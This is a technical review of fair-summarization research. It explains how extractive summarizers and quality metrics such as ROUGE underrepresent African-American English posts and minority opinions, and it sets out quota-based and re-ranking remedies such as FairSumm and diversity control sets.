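# Fair Summarization: Methods for Keeping Dialects and Minority Views in Summaries of Public Input

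## What a summarizer selects and what counts as a fair summary

Fair summarization is a line of research in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. It concerns texts by many authors, such as posts about a news event, product reviews, or responses to a government consultation. Software can condense thousands of these texts into a page, and most readers will never see what it leaves out. If the omissions fall more heavily on one group of people or one opinion, the summary misrepresents what the public said. Researchers measure these losses and build methods to prevent them. Much of their work concerns dialect, especially African-American English (AAE), which has its own grammar and vocabulary and is spoken mainly by Black Americans.

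### How a summarizer chooses

Extractive summarization copies some of the contributions, or sentences from them, word for word. Abstractive summarization restates their content in new words. Erkan and Radev (2011) explained this distinction in *LexRank* and wrote that abstractive summarization had not yet matured. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to write or classify text on instruction, now do it routinely.

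Extractive summaries are easier to audit because each line can be traced to one contribution and its group label, which records the dialect, gender or political side it comes from. Rewriting breaks that link, as Olabisi, Hudson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analyzing the Dialect Diversity in Multi-document Summaries*. A sentence like "many residents find the buses unreliable" may condense forty comments or two, and readers can't tell from it who wrote them.

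A classic extractive method scores every contribution and takes the highest-scoring ones until the summary is full. Many scores start from word counts. *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (Keswani and Celis, 2020) uses a version of TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency). It gives each word of a post the weight tf × log(N/n), where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the post, N is the number of posts and n is the number of posts that contain the word. A word that occurs in every post, such as "the", has a weight of zero because log 1 is zero. The post's score is the average weight of its words.

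A variant, Hybrid TF-IDF, counts tf over the whole collection instead of the single post, which reverses the effect on unusual spellings. Suppose 30 of 100 comments contain "night" and two contain "nite", once each. With natural logarithms, plain TF-IDF gives "nite" a weight of 3.9 and "night" only 1.2. Hybrid TF-IDF multiplies these by the totals, 2 and 30, giving about 8 for "nite" and 36 for "night". A writer who uses "nite" therefore gains an advantage under plain TF-IDF but is at a disadvantage under Hybrid TF-IDF. Length can matter too. One older method that Erkan and Radev describe adds up the weights of a sentence's important words without dividing by its length, so a longer sentence can accumulate a higher score.

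LexRank rates a sentence by how similar it is to the other sentences. It turns each sentence into a list of word counts, weights the counts by rarity, and computes the cosine between every two lists, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for sentences with no word in common. It links two sentences in a network if their cosine is above a chosen threshold. It then divides each sentence's score equally among its neighbours, so the score of sentence u is the sum of p(v)/deg(v) over its neighbours v, where p(v) is the score of v and deg(v) its number of links.

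The cosine counts only exact word matches. With all words weighted equally, "night bus always late" has a similarity of 0.75 to "night bus often late" but only 0.5 to "nite bus stay late", though all three make much the same complaint. With a threshold of 0.6, the last comment would have no neighbours. Erkan and Radev tested LexRank on news articles, where spelling hardly varies, so this is a consequence of their formula and not something they observed. They also wanted the scoring to keep out an off-topic document whose sentences resemble one another and little else. But comments from a small community that makes its own point in its own vocabulary can form the same pattern in the network.

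Keswani and Celis found that standard methods often under-select AAE posts. They suspect that structural differences of this kind are the cause but did not test this. In their Twitter data, AAE posts average about 8 words and posts in the language of White users about 11. They also cite a smaller AAE vocabulary, 57,000 distinct words against 258,000. That comparison is weak because they had about ten times as many posts of the other kind, and a larger collection nearly always contains more distinct words. An LLM has no such formula to inspect, so only tests of its output can show whether length or spelling matters.

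### Counting a fair share

*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) reported an early audit of summarizers for group balance and set out the standards that later work uses. Equal representation gives every group the same share of the summary, whatever its share of the input. Proportional representation gives each group the share it has in the input. No adverse impact, a looser version of the proportional standard, requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most-selected group's rate. This rule comes from US employment practice, where the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups.

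These can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, group A has sent in 80 comments and group B 20, and the summary has room for ten.

| Places for A and B | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Lower rate as a share of the higher | Representation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 6.25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0.6 |
| 9 and 1 | 11.25% | 5% | 44% | 0.8 |

Equal representation requires five comments from each group, and proportional representation requires eight from A and two from B. A split of 9 and 1 fails the 80% rule by a wide margin, although it is only one comment away from the proportional result. A split of 5 and 5 also fails by a wide margin, but to the disadvantage of the majority. With ten places, only 8 and 2 passes, because one comment more or less changes B's selection rate by five percentage points. The rule allows some variation only in longer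 summaries. With fifty places, A could have 39, 40 or 41.

The last column is the representation gap, which many later papers report. Olabisi and colleagues, who introduced it, subtract the smallest group's share of the summary from the largest group's share. A summary with three sentences from one group and one each from two others has a gap of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. *Fair Summarization* (Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal, 2024) defines the gap for two groups as the difference between their counts in the summary, divided by the summary's length. Under both definitions, zero means equal representation. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues write that the gap captures how well a summary reflects the groups' original proportions, which is true for their data because each group supplies the same number of tweets. It isn't true when the input is split 80 to 20, because a perfectly proportional summary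 then has a gap of 0.6.

Dash and colleagues decline to call any standard the best. Equal representation makes sense if readers want to know the range of what people said, and proportional representation if they will take the summary as a rough count. In a consultation, however, people decide for themselves whether to respond, so a group that makes up half of those affected may send in a fifth of the comments, and a summary proportional to the comments will underrepresent that group just as much.

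### Group, view and wording

All of these standards count contributions. The case for counting them depends on a link between who people are and what they think. Dash and colleagues checked for this link by asking annotators whether the groups in their data expressed different opinions. They reason that if the groups had agreed, one could argue that tweets from any one group would be enough. In their election data, the link is built in because the label records which side a tweet supports. A dialect label does not record an opinion, so a method may protect the number of contributions from a dialect group, the group's views, or its wording without protecting the other two.

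Suppose a city plans to end a night bus route, and five of the people who comment write in AAE. Four want the route kept because they work late. One of the four writes, "That bus be full after midnight, folks need it." The fifth would rather the money go to schools.

If an extractive summary has one place for the five AAE writers and fills it with the fifth comment, it gives the group the right number of places and keeps the dialect, but it omits the view of the other four. If the software picks "Shift workers rely on this route", from someone who writes standard English, the summary includes that view but no AAE writers. An abstractive summary might state that some respondents depend on the bus to get home from work, which keeps the view but loses the wording and possibly some of the meaning. In "That bus be full after midnight", for example, the AAE "be" means that the bus is regularly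 full, while the paraphrase "the bus was full" describes a single occasion. A summary might also quote that sentence under complaints about crowding, which keeps the wording but doesn't tell readers that the writer wanted the route to stay.

Linguists disagree about how much is lost when wording changes. In *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023) recount the objection that sentences in different dialects may be equivalent for some purposes but not for others. The standard English version may be enough for a planner who counts objections to the closure, but it would not be enough for someone who wants to know how residents speak about their city.

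### Before, during or after

Dash and colleagues sort remedies by the stage at which they act, a scheme they take from research on fair classification. A method can change the input, change the summarizer, or correct the output. In the invented case with 80 comments from group A and 20 from group B, a proportional method that changes the input would separate the two groups, run the summarizer on each, and take eight comments from A's summary and two from B's. A method that changes the summarizer would select from all 100 comments but take no more than eight from A. A method that corrects the output would go down the summarizer's finished ranking and skip A's comments once eight were in.

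All three select 8 comments from A and 2 from B, but not necessarily the same two from B. When each group's comments are entered separately, the software compares B's comments only with one another and ranks those typical of B highest. When it ranks the whole collection by similarity, it compares each comment mostly with A's comments, so the highest-ranked comments from B tend to be those written most like A's. A quota applied to this ranking guarantees B's places but may fill them with B's least distinctive comments.

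The boundaries are less clear with LLMs. Developers can change the summarizer itself by training it to cover groups evenly. Someone with access only to a finished model can rearrange the input, add an instruction about fairness, or check the summary and ask again.

### What the quality scores measure

Any of these steps may make a summary worse in other respects, so researchers report a quality score beside the fairness score. The most common is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin presented in *ROUGE* (2004). It counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with one or more human-written summaries, called references. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Recall divides the number of shared words by the length of the reference, precision divides it by the length of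 the summary, and the F-score combines the two.

If the reference summary is "residents want the night bus kept", the summary "residents want the night bus cut" means the opposite but shares five of its six words, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.83. "People oppose losing the late service" is much closer in meaning but shares only "the" and gets 0.17. This example is extreme, but the weakness matters more now that LLMs paraphrase so freely. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports that on most datasets ROUGE correlates weakly or even negatively with people's judgments of LLM summaries, though it is still somewhat useful where exact terms matter, as in law and medicine. ROUGE is also unreliable for judging good summaries. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites work in which ROUGE variants disagreed more as the summaries got better. And if the person who wrote the reference left out AAE posts, a summarizer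 that does the same will score well.

References are also expensive, which Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, give as the main reason for the growth of metrics that don't need them. One such metric is *SUPERT* (Gao, Zhao and Eger, 2020), which builds a stand-in for the reference from the first ten or fifteen sentences of each source document. It compares the summary with this stand-in using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for words of similar meaning, so paraphrases also earn credit. The score measures only relevance, meaning how much of the important source content the summary contains. Gao and colleagues designed SUPERT for news, where the important facts come first. Public comments have no such order. If each comment counts as a document, the stand-in is the whole input, in which the majority still dominates.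 If someone pastes the comments into one file, the stand-in is just the first ten or fifteen sentences of that file.

*BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) uses BART, a pretrained language model, to score how probable one text is given another by adding up the log probabilities of its words. Scores closer to zero are better. The paper proposes four uses, but only one, scoring a summary given its source, works without a human reference. Other scores in this family, such as BLANC and SummaQA, measure how much a summary helps a language model complete a language task or answer questions.

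*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) argues that reference-free metrics favour the output of models similar to the one inside the metric and disfavour human writing. An extractive summary of public comments consists entirely of human writing, so these metrics put it at a disadvantage against an LLM's prose. LLM judges are now a common alternative and handle paraphrase better. But according to *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), they also favour machine summaries over human ones, and this bias grows as the overlap between the two decreases.

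None of these scores uses group labels, so a summary with all ten places for group A could get the highest score. Dialect may even lower a summary's score. When Sun and colleagues tested metrics on Indian English and on varieties of Portuguese and Mandarin, a sentence with a changed meaning often scored higher than one that differed only in dialect. They did not test AAE, SUPERT or BARTScore. Still, a score based on the probability a language model assigns to each word is likely to be lower for text with spellings such as "dat" and "nite". A method that brings more AAE posts into a summary could then lose points for quality when only the spelling has changed.

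## FairSumm: selecting posts under group quotas

Dash and colleagues used eight standard extractive summarizers to produce 50-tweet summaries of three collections of tweets, then counted how many tweets each one selected from each group. The first collection has 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin and the second has 488 about the MeToo movement, both labelled by the writer's gender. The third has 2,120 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, of which 1,309 favour the Republican side, 658 the Democratic side and 153 neither. None of the collections is labelled by dialect. Six of the summarizers score tweets by formula, as LexRank does, and the other two are neural networks trained on news articles.

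From the Claritin collection, LexRank selected 34 of the 2,505 tweets by women (1.36%) and 16 of the 1,532 by men (1.04%). The men's rate is 77% of the women's, so the summary fails the 80% rule. Replacing one woman's tweet with a man's would have raised the ratio to 84%, enough to pass. Of the 24 summaries, 18 fail the rule, many by a wider margin. SumBasic, a method based on word frequencies, selected none of the neutral election tweets.

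Testing a summarizer on one collection is a poor guide to how well it will represent the same group in another. Dash and colleagues write that minorities are underrepresented in most cases, and on Claritin five of the eight summarizers did give men, the minority, less than their proportional share. But on MeToo, six of the eight underrepresented women, who wrote 56% of the tweets. One summarizer, LSA, selected 35 tweets by women on Claritin and only 20 on MeToo.

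The data give little evidence that these results arose because one group wrote better tweets. Men's and women's Claritin tweets averaged almost the same number of informative words (8.2 and 8.6) and overlapped about equally with human-written summaries. But only women mentioned serious side effects such as heart palpitations and shortness of breath, so a summary with too few tweets by women could miss a medical warning.

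### The score

FairSumm, the paper's main remedy, looks for the highest-scoring set of tweets that meets the group quotas. Dash and colleagues adapted the two parts of the score from *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization* (Lin and Bilmes, 2011), which dealt with news articles and had no quotas.

The first part is coverage. For every tweet i in the summary S, FairSumm adds up its similarity to every tweet j in the whole collection V:

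L(S) = Σ sim(i, j), for i in S and j in V

The similarity between two tweets is the cosine between their TF-IDF word vectors. A tweet that shares vocabulary with many others adds a lot of coverage, so selecting for coverage alone would tend to fill the summary with near copies of the most typical tweet.

The second part rewards diversity. A clustering algorithm first sorts the collection into K clusters of similar tweets, P₁ to P_K. Each tweet j has a reward r_j, which is its average similarity to the whole collection. FairSumm adds up the rewards of the selected tweets in each cluster, takes the square root of each sum, and adds the roots together:

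R(S) = Σₖ √(Σ r_j, for the selected tweets j in cluster Pₖ)

Lin and Bilmes illustrate the effect of the square root with three sentences. The first two are in the same cluster and have rewards of 4 and 9. The third is in another cluster and has a reward of 4. If the summary already contains the first sentence, adding the second would raise their cluster's root from √4 = 2 to √13 ≈ 3.6, a gain of 1.6. Adding the third would gain √4 = 2, so it is the better choice despite its lower reward.

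The total score is F(S) = λ₁L(S) + λ₂R(S), where the two weights set the balance between coverage (L) and diversity (R). This function is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns: a tweet never adds more to a summary than it would to a shorter version of it. Dash and colleagues attribute diminishing returns to both parts, but their coverage formula is a plain sum, so a tweet adds the same coverage however many similar tweets the summary already contains. Lin and Bilmes cap coverage, so once a summary covers a sentence well enough, adding more sentences like it doesn't raise the score for covering that sentence. This improved their results significantly. FairSumm has no cap and relies on the diversity part alone to discourage repetition.

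The reward r_j is a tweet's coverage divided by the number of tweets in the collection, so both parts favour wording that is common across the collection. A tweet about a rare side effect or with dialect spellings starts with a low value in both, and a quota for its group does not raise those values.

### The quota and the search

FairSumm sets the quotas as upper limits. For equal representation in a 50-tweet summary, the limits are 25 tweets by women and 25 by men. The sets of tweets that stay within these limits form a partition matroid. At one point the paper describes the limits as minimums, but its formula and worked example use maximums. Both readings give the same result, because the limits add up to the length of the summary, so a full summary must reach each one. The exception is when a group has fewer tweets than its quota, which would leave the summary short.

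Upper limits suit a search that starts with an empty summary and adds one tweet at a time, because any subset of a summary that meets the limits also meets them. Minimums lack this property, since an empty summary already violates them. They get much harder to guarantee when combined with another restriction, such as allowing each person at most one comment in the summary. In *Improved Algorithms for Fair Matroid Submodular Maximization*, Mahabadi, Sarkar and Tarnawski (2026) explain that one earlier algorithm for this case could guarantee only half of each group's minimum, rounded down, so a group with a minimum of one comment might get none.

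Their algorithm can come as close to the minimums as the user likes, on average, but the closer it comes, the weaker its guarantee for the score. With the setting that secures 90% of each minimum, it guarantees only about 5% of the best possible score, although its scores in their experiments were competitive. They also cite an earlier finding that if each person can belong to three or more groups, say by age, gender and neighbourhood, even determining whether any selection satisfies all the quotas is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

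FairSumm selects tweets using a threshold that falls step by step, starting at the highest score of any single tweet. The algorithm goes through the collection and adds each tweet that raises the summary's total score by at least the threshold, if its group's quota isn't full. It then divides the threshold by 1 + δ, where the user chooses δ, and goes through the collection again. When the threshold is very small, the algorithm sets it to zero for a last pass.

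Suppose a summary has room for two comments from group A and two from group B, and the threshold starts at 8 and halves after each pass (δ = 1). A's comments would add 8, 6 and 5 to the score, and B's would add 4.5 and 3. For simplicity, these values stay fixed as the summary grows. The first pass, at 8, selects A's best comment. The second, at 4, selects A's 6, skips A's 5 because A's quota is full, and selects B's 4.5. The third, at 2, selects B's 3. If A's 5 had come before A's 6 in the file, the second pass would have selected the 5 instead of the 6. The order of the input can therefore change the result when the steps are large. Smaller steps make this rarer but need more passes.

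The paper shows that this search always reaches at least half of the best F possible under the quotas when posts have one kind of label, such as gender. With two kinds, such as gender and political side, it reaches at least a third. A high F does not ensure that readers would find the summary good.

### Summarizing groups separately and re-ranking

ClasswiseSumm is a simpler method that splits the tweets by group, summarizes each group to its quota and joins the results. Dash and colleagues used FairSumm without quotas for the separate summaries, but any summarizer would work.

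ClasswiseSumm's weakness is repetition, because it summarizes each group without information about what it selected for the other. If men and women both complain that Claritin makes them drowsy, each group's summary may include that complaint, and it then appears twice in the joint summary. FairSumm clusters all the tweets together, so a second tweet about drowsiness adds less to the summary's score, whoever wrote it. The paper gives repetition as the probable reason for ClasswiseSumm's lower ROUGE scores but does not measure it directly.

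ReFaSumm is for organizations that want to keep their existing summarizer. It takes that summarizer's importance scores and re-ranks the tweets with a method that Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) developed in *FA\*IR* for ranking people, such as job candidates. The method puts each group's tweets in a separate queue, ordered from highest to lowest score. A table gives the minimum number of tweets the smaller group must have by each position in the list. If the group has fewer, its highest-scoring remaining tweet comes next. Otherwise, the method takes the highest-scoring remaining tweet from either queue.

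The table's minimums come from treating each place as a coin toss. If the target for the smaller group is one half, the chance that none of its members appears in the first three places is 12.5%, and in the first four, 6.25%. With a cut-off of 10%, the method allows the first case but rejects the second, so the group must have at least one tweet in the first four places. It needs only three in the first ten, which is far from equal representation. Dash and colleagues raised the cut-off to 50% because this gave the best ROUGE scores, and the table then requires 25 of the first 50 places.

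The re-ranking method handles only two groups, so the paper has no ReFaSumm results for the election tweets.

### Balance and ROUGE scores

Three annotators selected tweets for the reference summaries without any instruction about fairness. The table gives ROUGE-1 F-scores against these references. The numbers in brackets are the places in the summary for tweets by women and men or, in the last row, for Republican, Democratic and neutral tweets.

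| Collection | FairSumm's score without quotas | FairSumm, equal | FairSumm, proportional | ClasswiseSumm, equal | ClasswiseSumm, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 0.545 (37, 13) | 0.552 (25, 25) | 0.568 (31, 19) | 0.538 | 0.541 |
| MeToo | 0.569 (30, 20) | 0.613 (25, 25) | 0.648 (28, 22) | 0.569 | 0.622 |
| US election | 0.460 (34, 12, 4) | 0.467 (17, 17, 16) | 0.490 (31, 15, 4) | 0.467 | 0.454 |

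FairSumm scores higher with quotas than without them in every row. Quotas can't raise the best attainable value of F, but they can raise the ROUGE score, which measures overlap with the annotators' choices. Dash and colleagues suspect that the annotators, without being told to, represented opinions roughly in proportion to their share of the input, which would also explain why proportional quotas do best. The result therefore depends on the habits of three people. The Claritin gain from equal quotas, 0.007, is also too small to be strong evidence. It is safer to conclude that the quotas did no visible damage to FairSumm's summaries than that they improve summaries in general.

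Under equal quotas on Claritin, re-ranking lowered the ROUGE scores of four of the eight summarizers and raised those of the other four. When ReFaSumm changed LexRank's summary from 34 posts by women and 16 by men to 25 of each, the ROUGE-1 F-score fell from 0.393 to 0.370. LSA's ROUGE-2 score fell further, from 0.147 to 0.109.

Some of ReFaSumm's MeToo results are hard to reconcile with the description of the method. The table of required places sets a minimum for the smaller group but no maximum. LSA alone had already selected 30 tweets by men, the smaller group, so re-ranking should have left at least 30, but the paper reports 25. Another summarizer, DSDR, went from 32 tweets by women and 18 by men to 25 of each, and its ROUGE-1 F-score rose from 0.358 to 0.574, which is a very large gain if only seven of the 50 tweets changed. The Claritin figures for equal quotas don't have the first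 problem, because men had fewer than 25 places in all eight original summaries.

### Wrong and missing labels

All three methods need a group label for every tweet. For the MeToo collection, annotators looked at the account names and profiles behind 3,982 tweets, but they were all certain of the author's gender for only 488. Some of the others came from organizations, but the annotators couldn't determine the author's gender for many of them. A public body that received comments without such profiles would have even less information for labeling them.

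Software can guess the labels, but it makes some errors. To simulate these errors, Dash and colleagues randomly flipped the gender labels of 10%, 20% or 30% of the MeToo tweets, ran FairSumm on the altered labels, and checked the summaries against the true ones. They did this 100 times for each error rate. With 30% of labels wrong, the equal split of 25 women and 25 men became 29 and 21 on average, and the ROUGE-1 F-score fell from 0.613 to 0.590. The proportional split of 28 women and 22 men became 31 and 19, and the score fell from 0.648 to 0.610.

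Label errors alone would produce most of this drift. At an error rate of 30%, about 36% of the tweets labeled "man" are by women, and about 25% of those labeled "woman" are by men. Picking 25 tweets at random from each group would therefore give about 28 tweets by women. At that error rate, the equal quota has lost most of its effect, since FairSumm without quotas selects 30 tweets by women and 20 by men.

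Random flips are a mild test, however, because they give every tweet the same chance of a wrong label, while real classifiers can be much less accurate for one group than for another. In *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Celis (2020) simulated selecting 100 people from 500, of whom 40% belonged to a minority. Both groups had equally good scores. About 40% of the people labeled as minority belonged to the majority, but only about 10% of those labeled as majority belonged to the minority.

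A quota of 50 places for each label then gives the minority about 35 places, about 30 through its own label and 5 through the other. Selection by score alone would have given it about 40, so the quota lowers the minority's share instead of raising it as intended. Fairness, on a scale where 1 is best, dropped from about 0.81 without quotas to below 0.7 with the strictest ones.

Mehrotra and Celis avoid this by working with probabilities. Someone with a 60% probability of belonging to the minority counts as 0.6 of a minority member. In the example, 80 people with a minority label and 20 with a majority label would give an expected 48 + 2 = 50 minority members. Their method scored above 0.92 in the simulation. It needs accurate probabilities, which may be hard to obtain for short comments, and they tested it on hiring and image search, not on summaries. But the failure they avoid can affect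 any quota that relies on guessed labels. If a classifier often mistakes informal spelling for AAE, for example, a quota for AAE could go largely to people who don't speak it.

### Groups, opinions and what readers notice

Dash and colleagues raise an objection to their own methods that would hold even if every label were correct. Suppose two groups are the same size, but everyone in group A holds the same opinion while people in group B hold eight different ones. If each comment expresses one opinion, a ten-comment summary with equal quotas repeats A's opinion five times and has room for only five of B's eight. FairSumm's diversity part lowers the value of A's repeated comments, but once B has its five, the quota permits only comments from A. The 80% rule is only slightly more flexible. For the election tweets, the paper lists five splits that satisfy it, each with 29 to 32 Republican tweets.

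Dash and colleagues left open whether a summary should represent groups or opinions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that early research focused on demographic groups, while later work defines fairness as coverage of opinions.

Most of the same team then studied how fair readers found such summaries. For *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) used FairSumm to produce 21 summaries from a set of 50 election tweets and a set of 50 MeToo tweets. The summaries were each 15 tweets long and ranged from completely one-sided to balanced. One election summary, for instance, had twelve Democratic tweets, no Republican ones and three neutral ones. Six annotators aged 18 to 30, who were not told who had written the tweets, first read them all and listed the opinions in them. They then rated each summary on a four-step scale from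 "very fair" to "very unfair" and gave their reasons.

For the election summaries, the annotators' ratings followed the group counts. Most annotators called the lopsided summaries very unfair and the balanced ones very fair. For the MeToo summaries, the ratings were unrelated to the number of tweets by men and women, and the annotators mostly explained their ratings by how well the summary represented the opinions.

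The difference makes sense because the election labels record which side a tweet supports, and a gender label does not. Someone who reads a MeToo tweet often can't tell whether a man or a woman wrote it. A quota can therefore be met without making the summary look fairer. Gender quotas can still be worthwhile, because people may have a claim to be included whether or not readers notice. Readers can often recognize dialect from the wording, but the study did not test whether they would notice if it were missing.

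Shandilya and colleagues also compared the ratings with ROUGE scores, using reference summaries from a politically balanced group of 30 crowdworkers for the election and from ten annotators for MeToo. The correlation between a summary's ROUGE-1 score and the share of annotators who called it very fair was between 0.51 and 0.64. An election summary with twelve Republican tweets and no Democratic ones scored about as well as one with six of each.

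They proposed a different measure, which starts from the annotators' list of opinions. Each annotator scores every opinion from 1, if the summary represents it completely, to −1, if it is absent. The measure averages the scores for each opinion, then uses the Gini coefficient, a statistic economists use for income inequality, to calculate how unequal the averages are. The measure's correlation with the share of "very unfair" ratings was between 0.74 and 0.94.

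These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the same six people supplied both the fairness ratings and the opinion scores, and each correlation covers only six to eight summaries. The Gini coefficient is meant for quantities that can't be negative, so its values are hard to interpret on a scale that goes down to −1.

Because the hand scoring takes so much work, Shandilya and colleagues built an automatic version. It groups keywords that often occur together, treats each group as an opinion, assigns every tweet to the closest one, and compares the fractions of each opinion's tweets that reach the summary. Its results correlated with the hand-scored measure at 0.93 or higher. But keywords show a tweet's topic but not its position, so the measure could count "keep the night bus" and "scrap the night bus" as the same opinion.

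## Re-ranking posts with a small set of dialect-diverse examples

Posts rarely come with the dialect labels that quotas would require, and software that predicts these labels is hard to keep accurate as the way people write on social media changes. Keswani and Celis therefore developed a method that needs labels for only a few dozen example posts, which they call a diversity control set. Half of the examples are in AAE, and posts that resemble any of the examples move up the ranking. The idea comes from *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, in which Celis and Keswani (2019) used a varied set of photographs to diversify image search results for occupations.

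### Where the dialect labels come from

Although the method needs few labels, testing it requires many. Keswani and Celis used TwitterAAE, a collection of about 59 million US tweets from 2013 that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) describe in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Blodgett and colleagues labeled the tweets with a statistical model instead of having people read them. They first looked up the census area each tweet came from, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial makeup of these areas for each user. The model then learned which words are associated with each of four population groups and estimated how much of each tweet's wording belongs to each group. Because the estimate depends on the words as well as the place, one person's tweets can get very different scores.

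The model picks up features of AAE. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", and the model associated 30 of them with the African-American group. The AAE "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in tweets by users with high African-American scores as in those by users with high white scores.

Keswani and Celis kept only tweets with a probability of at least 99% for one of these two groups, which left about 102,000 AAE posts and 1.06 million others. This cutoff makes the labels clear but the sample unusual. Blodgett and colleagues found that AAE grammar is most common in tweets with an AAE probability of 70% to 80% and becomes rarer above that, perhaps because the highest-scoring tweets are short. Tweets above 90% averaged 7.1 tokens (words and symbols), compared with 9.4 across all levels. So the filter may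 have caused part of the difference in length between the AAE posts and the others.

The model is much less reliable outside Twitter. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics checked web texts that the model had classified as AAE. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the model gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23% of those it gave more than 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or artists' names. The Twitter labels may still be right, but consultation responses aren't tweets, so the model may be unreliable on them too. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) still applied it to health questions in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, though they called it an imperfect proxy.

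### Seven summarizers and their AAE posts

Keswani and Celis ran seven extractive summarizers on random collections of 5,000 tweets. They varied the AAE share from 8.7% to 90%, with 50 collections at each level. Four of the summarizers were TF-IDF, Hybrid TF-IDF and the network methods LexRank and TextRank. A fifth, Centroid-Word2Vec, ranks posts higher when their embeddings are close to the collection's average. MMR (maximum marginal relevance) re-ranks the TF-IDF results to avoid repetition, and SummaRuNNer is a neural network trained on news articles.

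In summaries of fewer than 200 posts, the summarizers mostly selected a smaller share of AAE posts than the input contained. This was also true of 50-post summaries when more than half of the input was in AAE, so the cause can't simply be that AAE posts were in the minority. Hybrid TF-IDF did better than the others in longer summaries. MMR and Centroid-Word2Vec screen out near-duplicates, but they still underrepresented AAE posts.

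The results varied more when Keswani and Celis summarized tweets that shared one of 35 keywords. For "funny" and "blessed", every summarizer underrepresented AAE posts. For "morning", the input was 20% AAE, but summaries by Hybrid TF-IDF and TextRank were at least 40% AAE.

Spelling alone does not easily explain the relative success of Hybrid TF-IDF, because its formula, unlike that of plain TF-IDF, puts spellings such as "nite" at a disadvantage. Keswani and Celis suspect that post length and vocabulary are causes. Researchers could test this by lengthening some AAE posts or standardizing their spelling and seeing whether the summarizers then chose them more often.

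### Scores and turns

The method starts from the importance scores of an existing summarizer. For every post x and every example z, it computes a combined score:

score(x, z) = (1 − α) × importance(x) + α × similarity(x, z)

The user sets α between 0 and 1. At 0 the examples don't affect the scores, and at 1 importance doesn't. Keswani and Celis mostly use 0.5.

Each example produces its own ranking of all the posts. In each round, the method adds from each example's ranking the highest post that is not yet in the summary. If the last round has fewer places than examples, the method fills them with the posts that have the highest combined scores.

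Suppose a summary has room for two of four comments on a night bus. Example A is "Them trains be late every day" and example B is "The trains are late every day". All the numbers are invented, and α is 0.5.

| Comment | Importance | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Shift workers rely on this route" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 2. "Please keep the night bus" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
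| 3. "It be packed after midnight" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 4. "Ain't no other way home from work" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Ranking by importance alone would fill the summary with comments 1 and 2. With the examples, the summary contains comment 3, chosen using A, and comment 2, chosen using B. A third place would go to comment 1, the next candidate for B, because its score of 0.75 beats the 0.60 of comment 4, the next candidate for A. Taking turns therefore guarantees equal treatment of the examples only in complete rounds. With 28 examples and 50 places, the first round fills 28 places, and the remaining 22 go to the highest-scoring posts in the second round.

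Taking turns also doesn't guarantee that an AAE example selects an AAE post. With α at 0.2, comment 1 gets the highest score for both examples (0.76 for A and 0.84 for B). A selects it, B selects comment 2, and the summary is the same as without the method. With α at 0.8, A selects comment 4, the least important of the four.

Different summarizers score importance on different scales, and the formula adds these scores to the similarities without rescaling them, so the same α can completely change one summarizer's selection and hardly affect another's. In some tests, Keswani and Celis raised α to 0.7 for Hybrid TF-IDF, LexRank and TextRank.

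They class the method as post-processing because it starts after the summarizer has scored the posts, although someone has to prepare the examples beforehand. This lets an organization keep its summarizer. But an LLM that writes a summary in its own words doesn't normally score each comment, so there is nothing to re-rank.

### What counts as similar

In the bus example, similarity depends on dialect, but in practice it also depends on subject. Keswani and Celis represent each post as an average of its word embeddings, weighted toward rarer words, and measure the similarity of two posts by the cosine between their averages. The embeddings come from word2vec, an older model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, trained here on 400 million tweets. It separated the two dialects better than the other two models they tried, including BERT, a neural network that takes a word's context into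 account.

A newer embedding model could weaken the method. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used a recent model to compare tweets in AAE with versions that people had rewritten in standard English. The average similarity was 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Because examples A and B mean the same thing, they would rank the four comments almost identically with such a model. The two halves of a control set would then differ mainly in the topics of their examples.

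Modern embeddings retain information about dialect. Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on embeddings of health questions, and these distinguished AAE questions from others almost perfectly, though software had produced the AAE versions, which probably made the task easier. One could base the similarity score on the features such a classifier uses, but that would bring back the dialect classifier that Keswani and Celis wanted to avoid. They suggest comparing only words that differ between dialects, but someone would still have to choose those words.

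### Choosing the 28 examples

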